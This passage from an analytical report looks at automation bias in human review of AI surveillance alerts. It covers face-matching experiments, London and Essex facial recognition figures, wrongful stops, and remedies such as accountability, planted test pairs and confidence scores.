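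A simple rule makes the same point about alerts. Suppose *p* is the chance that an alert is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of checking. Checking pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2 per cent of alerts are wrong and a careful check catches 80 per cent of the errors. A wrongful stop does £300 of harm, and a check costs £2 in operator time. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × £300 = £4.80, which is more than it costs.

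The answer changes if the operator considers only his own interests. If he bears a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a reprimand, a wrongful stop costs him £30. Checking is then worth only 48p to him but still takes £2 of effort, so he can rationally approve every alert even though the public loses by it. Checking is worthwhile for society if more than one alert in 120 is wrong, but for him only if more than one in 12 is.

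The rule also explains why the difficulty of checking matters. If the faces are so alike that a check catches only 30 per cent of errors, its expected benefit to society falls from £4.80 to £1.80, which is less than it costs. A slow search through old footage raises *c* instead. Vasconcelos and colleagues defended a similar account of costs and benefits after an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI. They argued that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but only under certain conditions, such as when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use.

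Each check is worth less when the software is more accurate. At the rate of false alerts that Essex Police reported before their pause, about one in 90, the benefit in this example would be about £2.70, barely worth the cost. If only one alert in 200 were wrong, it would be £1.20. But the rule measures only efficiency, and a police force might still owe everyone a check before an officer stops them, because treating people fairly involves more than avoiding expensive mistakes.

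People can also change a right answer to a wrong one while following a sensible policy. Westbrook's clinicians gained four correct answers for every one they lost. Nobody could have known in advance which changes would be mistakes, so refusing to change any answers would have produced worse results overall.

Researchers who study advice have a measure of how far people should move. The weight of advice, as Rosbach and colleagues explain, is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and her first estimate:

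weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40 per cent tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight is generally reasonable if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of her own estimate. On average, people move about 30 per cent of the way toward advice, so they usually give it too little weight. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the experts' own. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it is also roughly how a sensible person would treat a second opinion of equal quality.

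People should give more weight to a more accurate adviser. If two estimates are independent and unbiased, the most accurate average weights each by the inverse of its variance. An expert whose errors are typically twice as large as the machine's should therefore give the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8. Moving only halfway to the machine's estimate would be too cautious, even though it would sometimes turn a good estimate into a bad one.

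These arguments excuse some of the errors in the experiments, but not all. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and had little reason to expect that 30 per cent of the rest would be wrong. Skitka's students had a weaker excuse, because they knew the aid could be wrong and they could have checked it at a glance. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine made a mistake by their own standard, since they later said the fire message alone was not enough.

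Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that a miss is not proof that the person was at fault. But it does not follow that people check as often as they should. People often misjudge how reliable a machine is, and their employers may reward them for speed while somebody else bears the consequences of the errors.

### Distrust and selective adherence

People often follow good advice from machines less readily than bad advice, which suggests that they have no general tendency to obey machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians who had it missed most of its potential benefit. This was one trial with invented cases, and the physicians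 may have asked the model poorer questions than the researchers did, but excessive trust does not easily explain the result.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's good advice. It can exist alongside automation bias because people form different impressions of the same machine. Nourani and colleagues varied whether people first saw an AI's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw the weaknesses first, who underestimated what it could do. An operator who gets two false alerts on his first morning might distrust software that another operator trusts after a month without any.

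In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to the right balance. A short course could therefore lead a sceptical operator to rely on AI too much.

Selective adherence is a more serious challenge to the usual account of automation bias. It means following a machine's advice when it agrees with one's existing beliefs and discounting it when it does not. In three studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked a total of 2,854 participants to make decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of an algorithm's scores. They did not find automation bias, but participants were more inclined to end the contracts of low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of similarly scored teachers with Dutch names.

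Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers, whose work is closer to surveillance. The officers considered a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and received a recommendation that matched or conflicted with their own judgement. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias and concluded that officers mainly followed advice that confirmed what they already thought. Bashkirova and Krpan reached a similar conclusion about mental health practitioners.

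Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation cannot explain why Gaube's radiologists relied on advice they rated poorly. The mental health practitioners may also have been unusually reluctant to use AI. Confirmation also has difficulty explaining the mammography results, since radiologists who would have had no prior opinion about a patient still followed the wrong suggestions. The two effects may occur in different situations. A person with no firm view of ambiguous evidence can form one from the machine's answer, while someone who already has a view may use the answer to justify it.

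Measuring only how often an operator follows wrong alerts would hide selective adherence. Suppose an operator sees 100 false alerts about teenagers and 100 about older adults. He approves 80 of the alerts about teenagers, because teenagers look like troublemakers to him, and 20 of those about older adults. A colleague without this prejudice approves 50 from each group. Both approve half of the false alerts, so they appear equally biased toward the machine, but the prejudiced operator sends officers after four times as many innocent teenagers as innocent older adults. A police force could detect the difference only by comparing its operators' errors for each group.

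## Do surveillance operators correct the machine's mistakes?

People are bad at judging whether two pictures show the same stranger, even without a machine. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photo cards with the people presenting them and accepted 14 per cent of the cards that showed somebody else. On a standard face-matching test, they did no better than the general population. Some officers were very accurate, but not because they had more experience or training.

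Surveillance operators have a further difficulty, because they know what the software has concluded before they look at the faces.

### Judging two faces after seeing a verdict

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) modelled the experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* on airport passport gates, where an officer supervises the software. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged whether 210 pairs of photographs showed the same person; 15 pairs showed two different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and unresolved for the rest.

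In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students to check each pair carefully, because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often students judged the pairs correctly.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Correct label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
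| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

In live facial recognition, a false alert occurs when the software labels two different people as the same person. Students checking for such mistakes caught 48 per cent of them and wrongly rejected 15 per cent of the correct "same" labels. When they had no labels to check, they recognised 69 per cent of the pairs of different people as different.

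In the third experiment, students saw no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs, and at first the computer showed them whether each answer was right. This is closer to the experience of an operator whose software has worked well for weeks. In the last 70 pairs, when a pair showed two different people, students' accuracy was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. But each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label, so the accuracy for wrong labels is based on only 30 answers.

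Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found a smaller effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave adults in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw no labels, and others saw labels of "same person" or "different people", which the survey attributed to either a computer or a human. Half the labels were wrong. The analysis covered 343 people.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell faces apart from how much resemblance they require before they say "same". If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that people accept and *F* is the share of different-person pairs they accept, then:

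*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means people distinguish the pairs better, and a lower *c* means they accept a weaker resemblance as a match.

| Label | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

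The labels clearly changed people's response bias (*c*). They may not have affected people's ability to tell faces apart (*d′*), since the confidence intervals overlapped, but the study could have missed a small loss. Howard and colleagues argue that a label changes how people interpret the faces, rather than distracting people from them as Fysh and Bindemann's work had suggested. This would explain how an operator can look carefully at a false alert and still approve it.

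People more often said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's, but labels attributed to either source swayed them equally. This is a reason for the engagement officer to judge the pictures before hearing the operator's opinion.

Checking also gets harder when faces are harder to see or time is short. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect from time pressure, which operators of live facial recognition can rarely avoid.

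### People who overrule a better judge

Both sets of labels were wrong far more often than modern software is, and the researchers chose which pairs to mislabel without regard to which ones are hard for software. Carragher and Hancock (2022) addressed both problems in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. They ran a real algorithm on a set of face pairs. It made no mistakes, so they reversed its verdict on the pairs that were hardest for it to classify.

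In the first experiment, 99 people judged 84 pairs alone and then judged another 84. For the second set, 53 of them saw the software's verdicts, and the researchers told them truthfully that 97.6 per cent were correct. The other 46 had no help.

| | First 84 pairs | Second 84 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People who received verdicts | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| People who did not | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| Software alone | | 97.6% |

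People were more accurate with the software than without it, but much less accurate than the software alone. The software was wrong about two of the 84 pairs, while people using it were wrong about 14 on average. At least 12 of those 14 mistakes must have come from overruling the software when it was right.

Participants were also poor at finding the software's two mistakes. When it wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell 15 percentage points below its unaided level, compared with 3 points in the group that saw no verdicts. In a later experiment, the researchers placed the software's errors on pairs that more than 89 per cent of people had judged correctly unaided, and participants still often failed to correct them.

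The participants therefore made mistakes in both directions, which neither blind obedience nor general distrust can explain alone. They seem to have had little idea which of the machine's verdicts were wrong. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later compared these results with statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*. According to a later paper with two of the same authors, the results resembled those predicted by some of the least efficient models.

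The first two experiments in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) used software that made no mistakes on the 160 pairs of faces, only a tenth of which showed different people. The researchers told participants that the software was more than 99.9 per cent accurate. Participants could have scored 100 per cent by copying its answers, but none of the 110 did.

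Participants in one experiment saw the software's similarity score, and those in the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". They also became as confident about borderline cases as about easy ones, whereas those who saw the score followed the software less when it was close to the threshold.

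The paper attributes this bias to seeing only the software's verdict. But in its third experiment, people who had no software were about as inclined to answer "match" as those who saw only verdicts. The rarity of mismatches may have biased both groups, and the similarity scores may have reduced that bias.

### Did anyone do better than the software?

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people used simulated software that was right 95 per cent of the time. Most improved with its help, but on average participants still did worse than the software alone. A few scored 100 per cent, so they accepted every correct verdict and reversed every wrong one. Human review can therefore work as intended, at least for some people over a short test.

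People who trusted the software more also gained more from it. This does not show that trusting operators are better safeguards, because someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 95 per cent, well above the average person, without catching any of the software's mistakes.

Carragher and Hancock cite earlier research in which a weighted average of human and algorithmic judgements, each made without knowledge of the other, was more accurate than either alone. Police operators usually review the software's decisions, which people in those studies did not do, so the result does not support the way police currently use the software.

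### Do trained staff do better?

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, who might perform worse than staff who do the work every day. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on a task like retrospective facial recognition, using software from Cognitec. UK police have used a later Cognitec product to search the national database. In the test, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned eight faces similar to the applicant's. Staff had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant's earlier picture or decide that it was not there.

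| Group | People tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff had worked for the passport office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better. Half the lists did not contain the applicant, so a person who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the review staff. But that person would never have caught a fraud, whereas the staff did find some of the right faces.

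The specialists were less likely than everyone else to pick the wrong face, but missed the right one about as often. Avoiding wrong matches is useful in a police search, where a wrong match can make an innocent person a suspect. The study included only seven specialists, however, and could not establish whether training, practice or natural ability explained their results.

White and colleagues suggest that searching such a large database makes the operator's job harder, because the software finds closer lookalikes. The experiment may also overstate how well the staff do in ordinary work, since people tend to miss rare targets and real fraud is much rarer than in the experiment, where it occurred in half the lists.

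### What London's operators did

The Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition on the street ten times between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six trials, which researchers watched from the control rooms and alongside officers on the ground. The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse.

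| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators rejected the match | 16 |
| Operators approved it, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was right | 8 |

Operators approved 26 alerts. Officers stopped 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified. The operators' review still did some good, because officers would have approached 16 more people, most of them probably innocent, if they had tried to stop everyone the software flagged.

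On these figures, operators caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53 per cent. That maximum assumes that all 16 people whose alerts operators rejected were innocent, although nobody checked their identities, and that all four people lost in the crowd were on the watchlist. Even if both assumptions are right, the sample is so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36 and 70 per cent.

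The result is close to the 48 per cent in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, but it doesn't prove that the software biased the operators. Fussey and Murray found that operators reviewed alerts inconsistently and with a "presumption to intervene". An operator might have doubted a match but approved it anyway, because a conversation on the street would settle whether it was correct. That would be a decision about what justifies a stop, which a police force could change by requiring a closer resemblance. Automation bias would mean that the software's match had made the two faces look more alike to the operator than they were.

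The BBC reported more recent figures from the Metropolitan Police, whose cameras falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Four of them were not stopped, and none of the ten was arrested. If operators rejected all four matches, they caught 40 per cent of the errors, but officers may have failed to reach some of those four people. With only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in six to two in three.

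In both sets of figures, speaking to the person seems to have been a much better check than comparing the pictures. In all 14 mistaken stops in the trials, officers established that they had the wrong person. But this check happens only after police have stopped an innocent person.

This is very little evidence for judging a safeguard that police use in hundreds of deployments a year. The trials are more than seven years old and produced 42 usable alerts. The experiments produced far more data, but none tested police operators on live alerts in which mistakes were as rare as they are now.

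### From false alerts to wrongful stops

Even an uncertain estimate can show how much the number of innocent people stopped depends on the operator. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by and ten targets, the software raised nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If the operator rejects 90 per cent of the false alerts, about ten innocent people will be stopped. If the operator rejects only 60 per cent, the number rises to about 40.

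The operator can also reject correct alerts. Suppose the software raises *T* correct and *F* false alerts, and the operator approves a share *a* of the correct ones and rejects a share *r* of the false ones. If officers stop everyone whose alert the operator approves:

targets stopped = *aT*

innocent people stopped = (1 − *r*)*F*

The last two rows of the table use the rates from the experiments in which people saw a "same" verdict.

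| Operator | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts approved | Innocent people stopped | Targets stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Rejects most false alerts | 90% | 100% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Rejects fewer | 60% | 100% | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment | 48% | 85% | 52 | 7.7 | 13% |
| Howard and colleagues | 75% | 72% | 25 | 6.5 | 21% |

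The case for human review is strong because, with this many false alerts, even a mediocre operator prevents dozens of wrongful stops and loses only one to three targets.

The case for having operators review alerts is weaker when the software is very accurate. Before pausing their use of facial recognition, Essex Police recorded about 350 correct alerts and four false ones. An operator who performed like the students in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment would have spared about two innocent people and let more than 50 wanted people walk past. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the police wanted those people.

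Real operators may reject far fewer correct alerts than the students did. After Essex resumed deployments, officers intervened in 143 of the 173 cases that the force counted as correct. If that count is right, operators rejected at most 30 correct alerts, or 17 per cent. The true number is probably lower, because officers may have lost some people in the crowd or had another reason not to approach them. When an operator wrongly dismisses an alert, the wanted person walks away and usually nobody discovers the mistake.

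The engagement officer can prevent more of the wrongful stops. If she and the operator each independently reject 60 per cent of false matches, officers stop 16 of the 100 innocent people, compared with 40 if she simply accepts the operator's opinion.

### Wrongful arrests and other causes

One test of whether automation bias explains a mistake police made after a false match is whether the same person, with the same evidence but without the machine's verdict, would have decided differently. In some well-known cases they would not have, or nobody can tell, so acting on a false match does not by itself show automation bias.

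Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph among its possible matches. In their report to Detroit police, they warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

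A Detroit detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams, and the police obtained a warrant and detained him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

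The state examiner who passed on the match may have trusted the software too much, but the later failure was mainly in the investigation. The line-up did not independently confirm the match, though it appeared to. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone who knew the thief only from that video was likely to choose him too. The detectives could have looked for evidence that didn't depend on his face, such as where he had been on the day of the theft.

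Information about a suspect can also distort the comparison. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a picture of a culprit with three faces that software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly paired each face with a confidence score in one task and with a piece of biographical information in another. People thought the face with the high score or the incriminating information looked most like the culprit, and they misidentified the person with the incriminating information most often. A detective who knows that a candidate has a record for theft might therefore make the same mistake even without trusting the software.

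The mistake may also be in the records. During the London trials, the software sometimes correctly identified people whom the watchlist still listed as wanted for a serious offence, though the courts had already dealt with it. Officers then found that these people were wanted for something less serious and arrested them for that. Even perfect face matching would not have prevented those stops, and the force needed to keep its watchlist up to date.

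Police responded to a false gun alert at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though human reviewers had cancelled it. On 20 October 2025, software that searches the school's camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a crisp packet outside the building. According to the school, the district's security staff cancelled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him.

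The people responsible for checking the software caught its mistake. Training them to look more carefully would not have helped the boy, who needed the cancellation to reach the principal, and then the police, before anyone drew a gun.

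## What makes operators check better?

The reviewers in Baltimore County caught the software's mistake, but operators often miss such mistakes. Researchers have tried many ways of making people check more carefully, though hardly any of these trials involved surveillance staff. Most used students in simulators or people comparing faces online, so a police force that adopts a remedy is usually relying on evidence from another kind of work.

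### Answering for the decision

Operators who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look at the evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with 181 students on a simulated flying task. Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for their speed. A supervisor who asks operators only about response times may therefore get quick approvals and no extra checking.

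The effect is less clear among professionals. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that might be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

Simply telling people that a decision is their responsibility seems to do little to make them check better, as Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues found in their hiring experiment, *Check the box!* (2023).

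Having something at stake may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

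Accountability can also make operators reject too many alerts. If a force blames an operator only for wrongful stops, he can protect himself by rejecting every alert, so the force also has to examine the correct alerts he dismissed.

### Adding a second person

Pairs of students did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulations, so a second reviewer should at least judge the pictures independently.

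Even if two reviewers make their errors independently, requiring both to approve a match before officers stop anyone means missing more targets. Suppose each reviewer catches 48 per cent of false matches and accepts 85 per cent of correct ones, like the students in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment. Out of 100 false alerts and nine correct ones, officers would on average stop 27 innocent people instead of 52, but only 6.5 targets instead of 7.7. In practice, the second reviewer would probably prevent fewer wrongful stops than this, because two people tend to find the same lookalikes confusing. European law requires a second person in some cases of remote identification, but the simulations suggest that the number of reviewers matters less than their independence.

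### Warnings and practice with failures

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but training helped in several experiments.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Kupfer and colleagues found that just telling people about possible system errors can have a similar effect. The people they told examined candidates' data more closely and rated their own decisions more highly, though higher self-ratings are weaker evidence than better choices of candidates would be.

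The two claims are mostly compatible. Bahner's training reduced complacency without eliminating it, so it did not "prevent" the problem in the review's sense. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, a briefing about automation bias also reduced only one type of error, commission errors, and not omission errors. This makes sense, because someone who has learned to doubt an instruction still needs a reason to look when the machine gives no instruction. A force could therefore expect such training to help operators judge false alerts, but not notice thefts the software missed.

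The timing of training may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A recruit who sees only correct alerts in the first month is learning to approve them. Showing recruits the software's worst mistakes in their first week would be better.

Warnings given during the work are easier to ignore. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

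Choosing operators who are good at matching faces might help as much as training them. In one of the face-matching experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who were more accurate without help also made better use of the software, closing a larger share of the gap between their unaided score and a perfect one. A force can measure this ability in half an hour, before paying for any training.

### Showing how sure the machine is

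An operator who knows only that software is right 95 per cent of the time cannot tell which of its alerts are wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 flying instructors an aid for detecting ice on a simulated aircraft. Half knew its overall reliability, and half saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The group that saw the updates stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

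Face-matching software already produces a similarity score that might serve the same purpose. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, seeing the score made people more cautious about borderline pairs. But Carragher and Hancock had earlier found no benefit from adding the score to the software's verdict. Their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment may have missed changes in confidence.

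A score can also mislead. Stewart and Kukucka used random scores, and participants picked a candidate in 74 per cent of the tasks with scores, even though all the candidates were innocent. The pilots' confidence display and Mueller's scores, however, carried real information. A force should therefore test how often alerts at a given score are wrong on its own cameras before showing that score to operators. Preferably, operators should see the score only after they have formed an opinion.

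Another option is to give operators information without a recommendation. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in an aircraft identification task, in *Status or Recommendation*, and found that wrong recommendations hurt performance more than wrong information about the aircraft. In a car park, "tried four door handles in two minutes" is information the operator can look for in the video, while "suspected thief" is a recommendation. This approach is harder to use with live face matching, because the alert itself amounts to a recommendation.

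Explanations don't always help operators check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The maze experiment suggested that explanations help only when they make an answer easy to check. A list of the door handles a man tried, with the time of each attempt, does this because the operator can go straight to those seconds of video. A coloured map of the facial features that produced a match probably doesn't, since the operator still has to compare the faces.

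### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer should stop that answer from becoming their starting point. In one-off decisions, according to *AI Watchdog*, methods that make people decide first or that withhold information have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three such methods failed in a trial in which 373 participants used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

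Automation bias can remain in face matching even when people make their own decision before seeing the software's. In the 2025 experiment *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether they matched. They then saw the verdict of simulated software, which was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and decided again. Their overall accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent. On the pairs the software got wrong, however, accuracy fell by 31 per cent of its initial level when people had ten seconds to look, and by about 45 per cent when they had two or five.

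People who had been guessing switched to the software's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent of the time for those who had been sure of their first answer. Recording a first opinion therefore seems to protect an innocent person mainly when the operator is sure of it. The experiment had no group that saw the software's answer first, so it cannot show whether deciding first reduced the bias. The pictures had also disappeared by the time the software's answer appeared, and an operator who could look again might be less likely to switch.

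Deciding before seeing the software's suggestion can also make people stubborn. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues seemed reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. When the software is far more accurate than the person, that reluctance will cause many mistakes.

In live facial recognition, unlike in these experiments, an operator who sees an alert already knows that the software has found a match. To get the operator's own judgement first, the force would have to mix in pairs that the software had not matched.

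### Would more false alerts keep operators awake?

Macnish suggests that tolerating false positives could keep operators alert. If, say, 60 per cent of alerts were false, an operator would know he could not simply approve them.

People are worse at catching mistakes when mistakes are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when only one pair in ten was. The same effect was already known from baggage screening, and other researchers have since found it in professionals.

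But unreliability alone does not make people vigilant. In the engine-gauge experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did badly with a monitor whose reliability stayed constant, including those whose monitor missed nearly half of the malfunctions.

People may also stop responding to alerts, because false alarms often cause them to neglect automation (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). When Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms of differing reliability, about 90 per cent of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. An operator who did the same with Macnish's system would act on about 40 per cent of alerts and, unless he could tell true alerts from false ones, would ignore most of the real targets.

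Frequent false alerts do not always lead operators to neglect true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control, 45 per cent of which were false. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and had often dealt with the problem before the alert. An operator comparing two faces also has some independent evidence, but it is much less clear than radar.

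London's street trials come closest to a field test of Macnish's idea. As many as 71 per cent of the alerts were false, and operators still approved almost half of the false ones.

The proposal would also expose many more people to a wrongful stop. For 60 per cent of alerts to be false in Essex, the system would have had to produce 525 false alerts, instead of four, alongside the 350 or so correct ones before the pause. Even if the Essex operators rejected none of the four, operators facing 525 would have to reject more than 99 per cent of them to let through no more. A lower threshold would find some additional targets, which Macnish could fairly count as a benefit, but keeping operators attentive is a poor reason to put hundreds of strangers under suspicion.

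### Planted tests, rotation and practice

Planting errors in a surveillance system's output can let operators see mistakes often without involving any passer-by. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the machine displays a notice that it was a test. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. However, their participants searched simulated luggage, and a screener could become good at spotting inserted pictures without getting better at finding real weapons.

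Mitchell and colleagues point out that missed test items are direct evidence that a reviewer's judgement has declined. Such evidence is hard to get any other way when the software makes few mistakes. By planting 50 false matches, a force could estimate the share an operator catches to within about 14 percentage points. The screen identifies each test as soon as the operator answers, so he has less reason to develop the distrust of real alerts that Bainbridge feared.

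Planting test pairs would take little of the operator's time in live facial recognition because there are so few real alerts. The Victoria deployment produced three in a day. People comparing faces without time pressure take about five or six seconds per pair, so 20 planted pairs would take the operator about two minutes. In half of the pairs, both images should show the same person, or the operator could score well by rejecting every pair.

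Some experimental evidence suggests that manual practice helps. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes midway through a session caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. A CCTV operator could spend part of each shift following people on camera without alerts, though this would bring back some of the prejudice and voyeurism that blinkering is meant to prevent.

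The case for rotation is inferred mostly from the decline in attention after half an hour. That decline matters to someone watching uneventful screens, but a van operator with three alerts a day has a different problem. Rotation could still make the work more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. A police force can't skip the other cases, because each alert may lead to a stop, but it can keep the number of alerts low enough for an operator to examine every one.

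### Patriot, AEGIS and the organisation's default

Two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, show how much depends on the organisation around the operator. Their functions are very similar. Both can track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and fire without human input unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use them.

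Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode of the Patriot missile system, and critics said operators' training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the wrong target. One researcher concluded that such a system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

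The Navy gives people a larger role in identifying radar tracks. Several qualified sailors help with each one, and a training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

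These disasters show that an operator can fail by trusting a machine or by disregarding it, and that it matters what an organisation tells people to do when they are unsure. A few cases from different wars cannot show which policy is safer, especially without a count of how often each worked. A Navy manual from 1991 told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact had not given the correct friendly response. The "presumption to intervene" that Fussey and Murray saw in London had a similar effect, with far milder consequences.

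Paperwork is a poor guide to whether an organisation's operators check well. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. A police force could truthfully state on a checklist that its operators know about automation bias, even if they approve every mistake planted to test them.

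### Reviewing one face-match alert

Suppose the software matches a woman outside a station with a photograph of someone wanted for missing a court date. The match scores 0.66, just above the threshold of 0.64. The procedure below combines the best-supported remedies.

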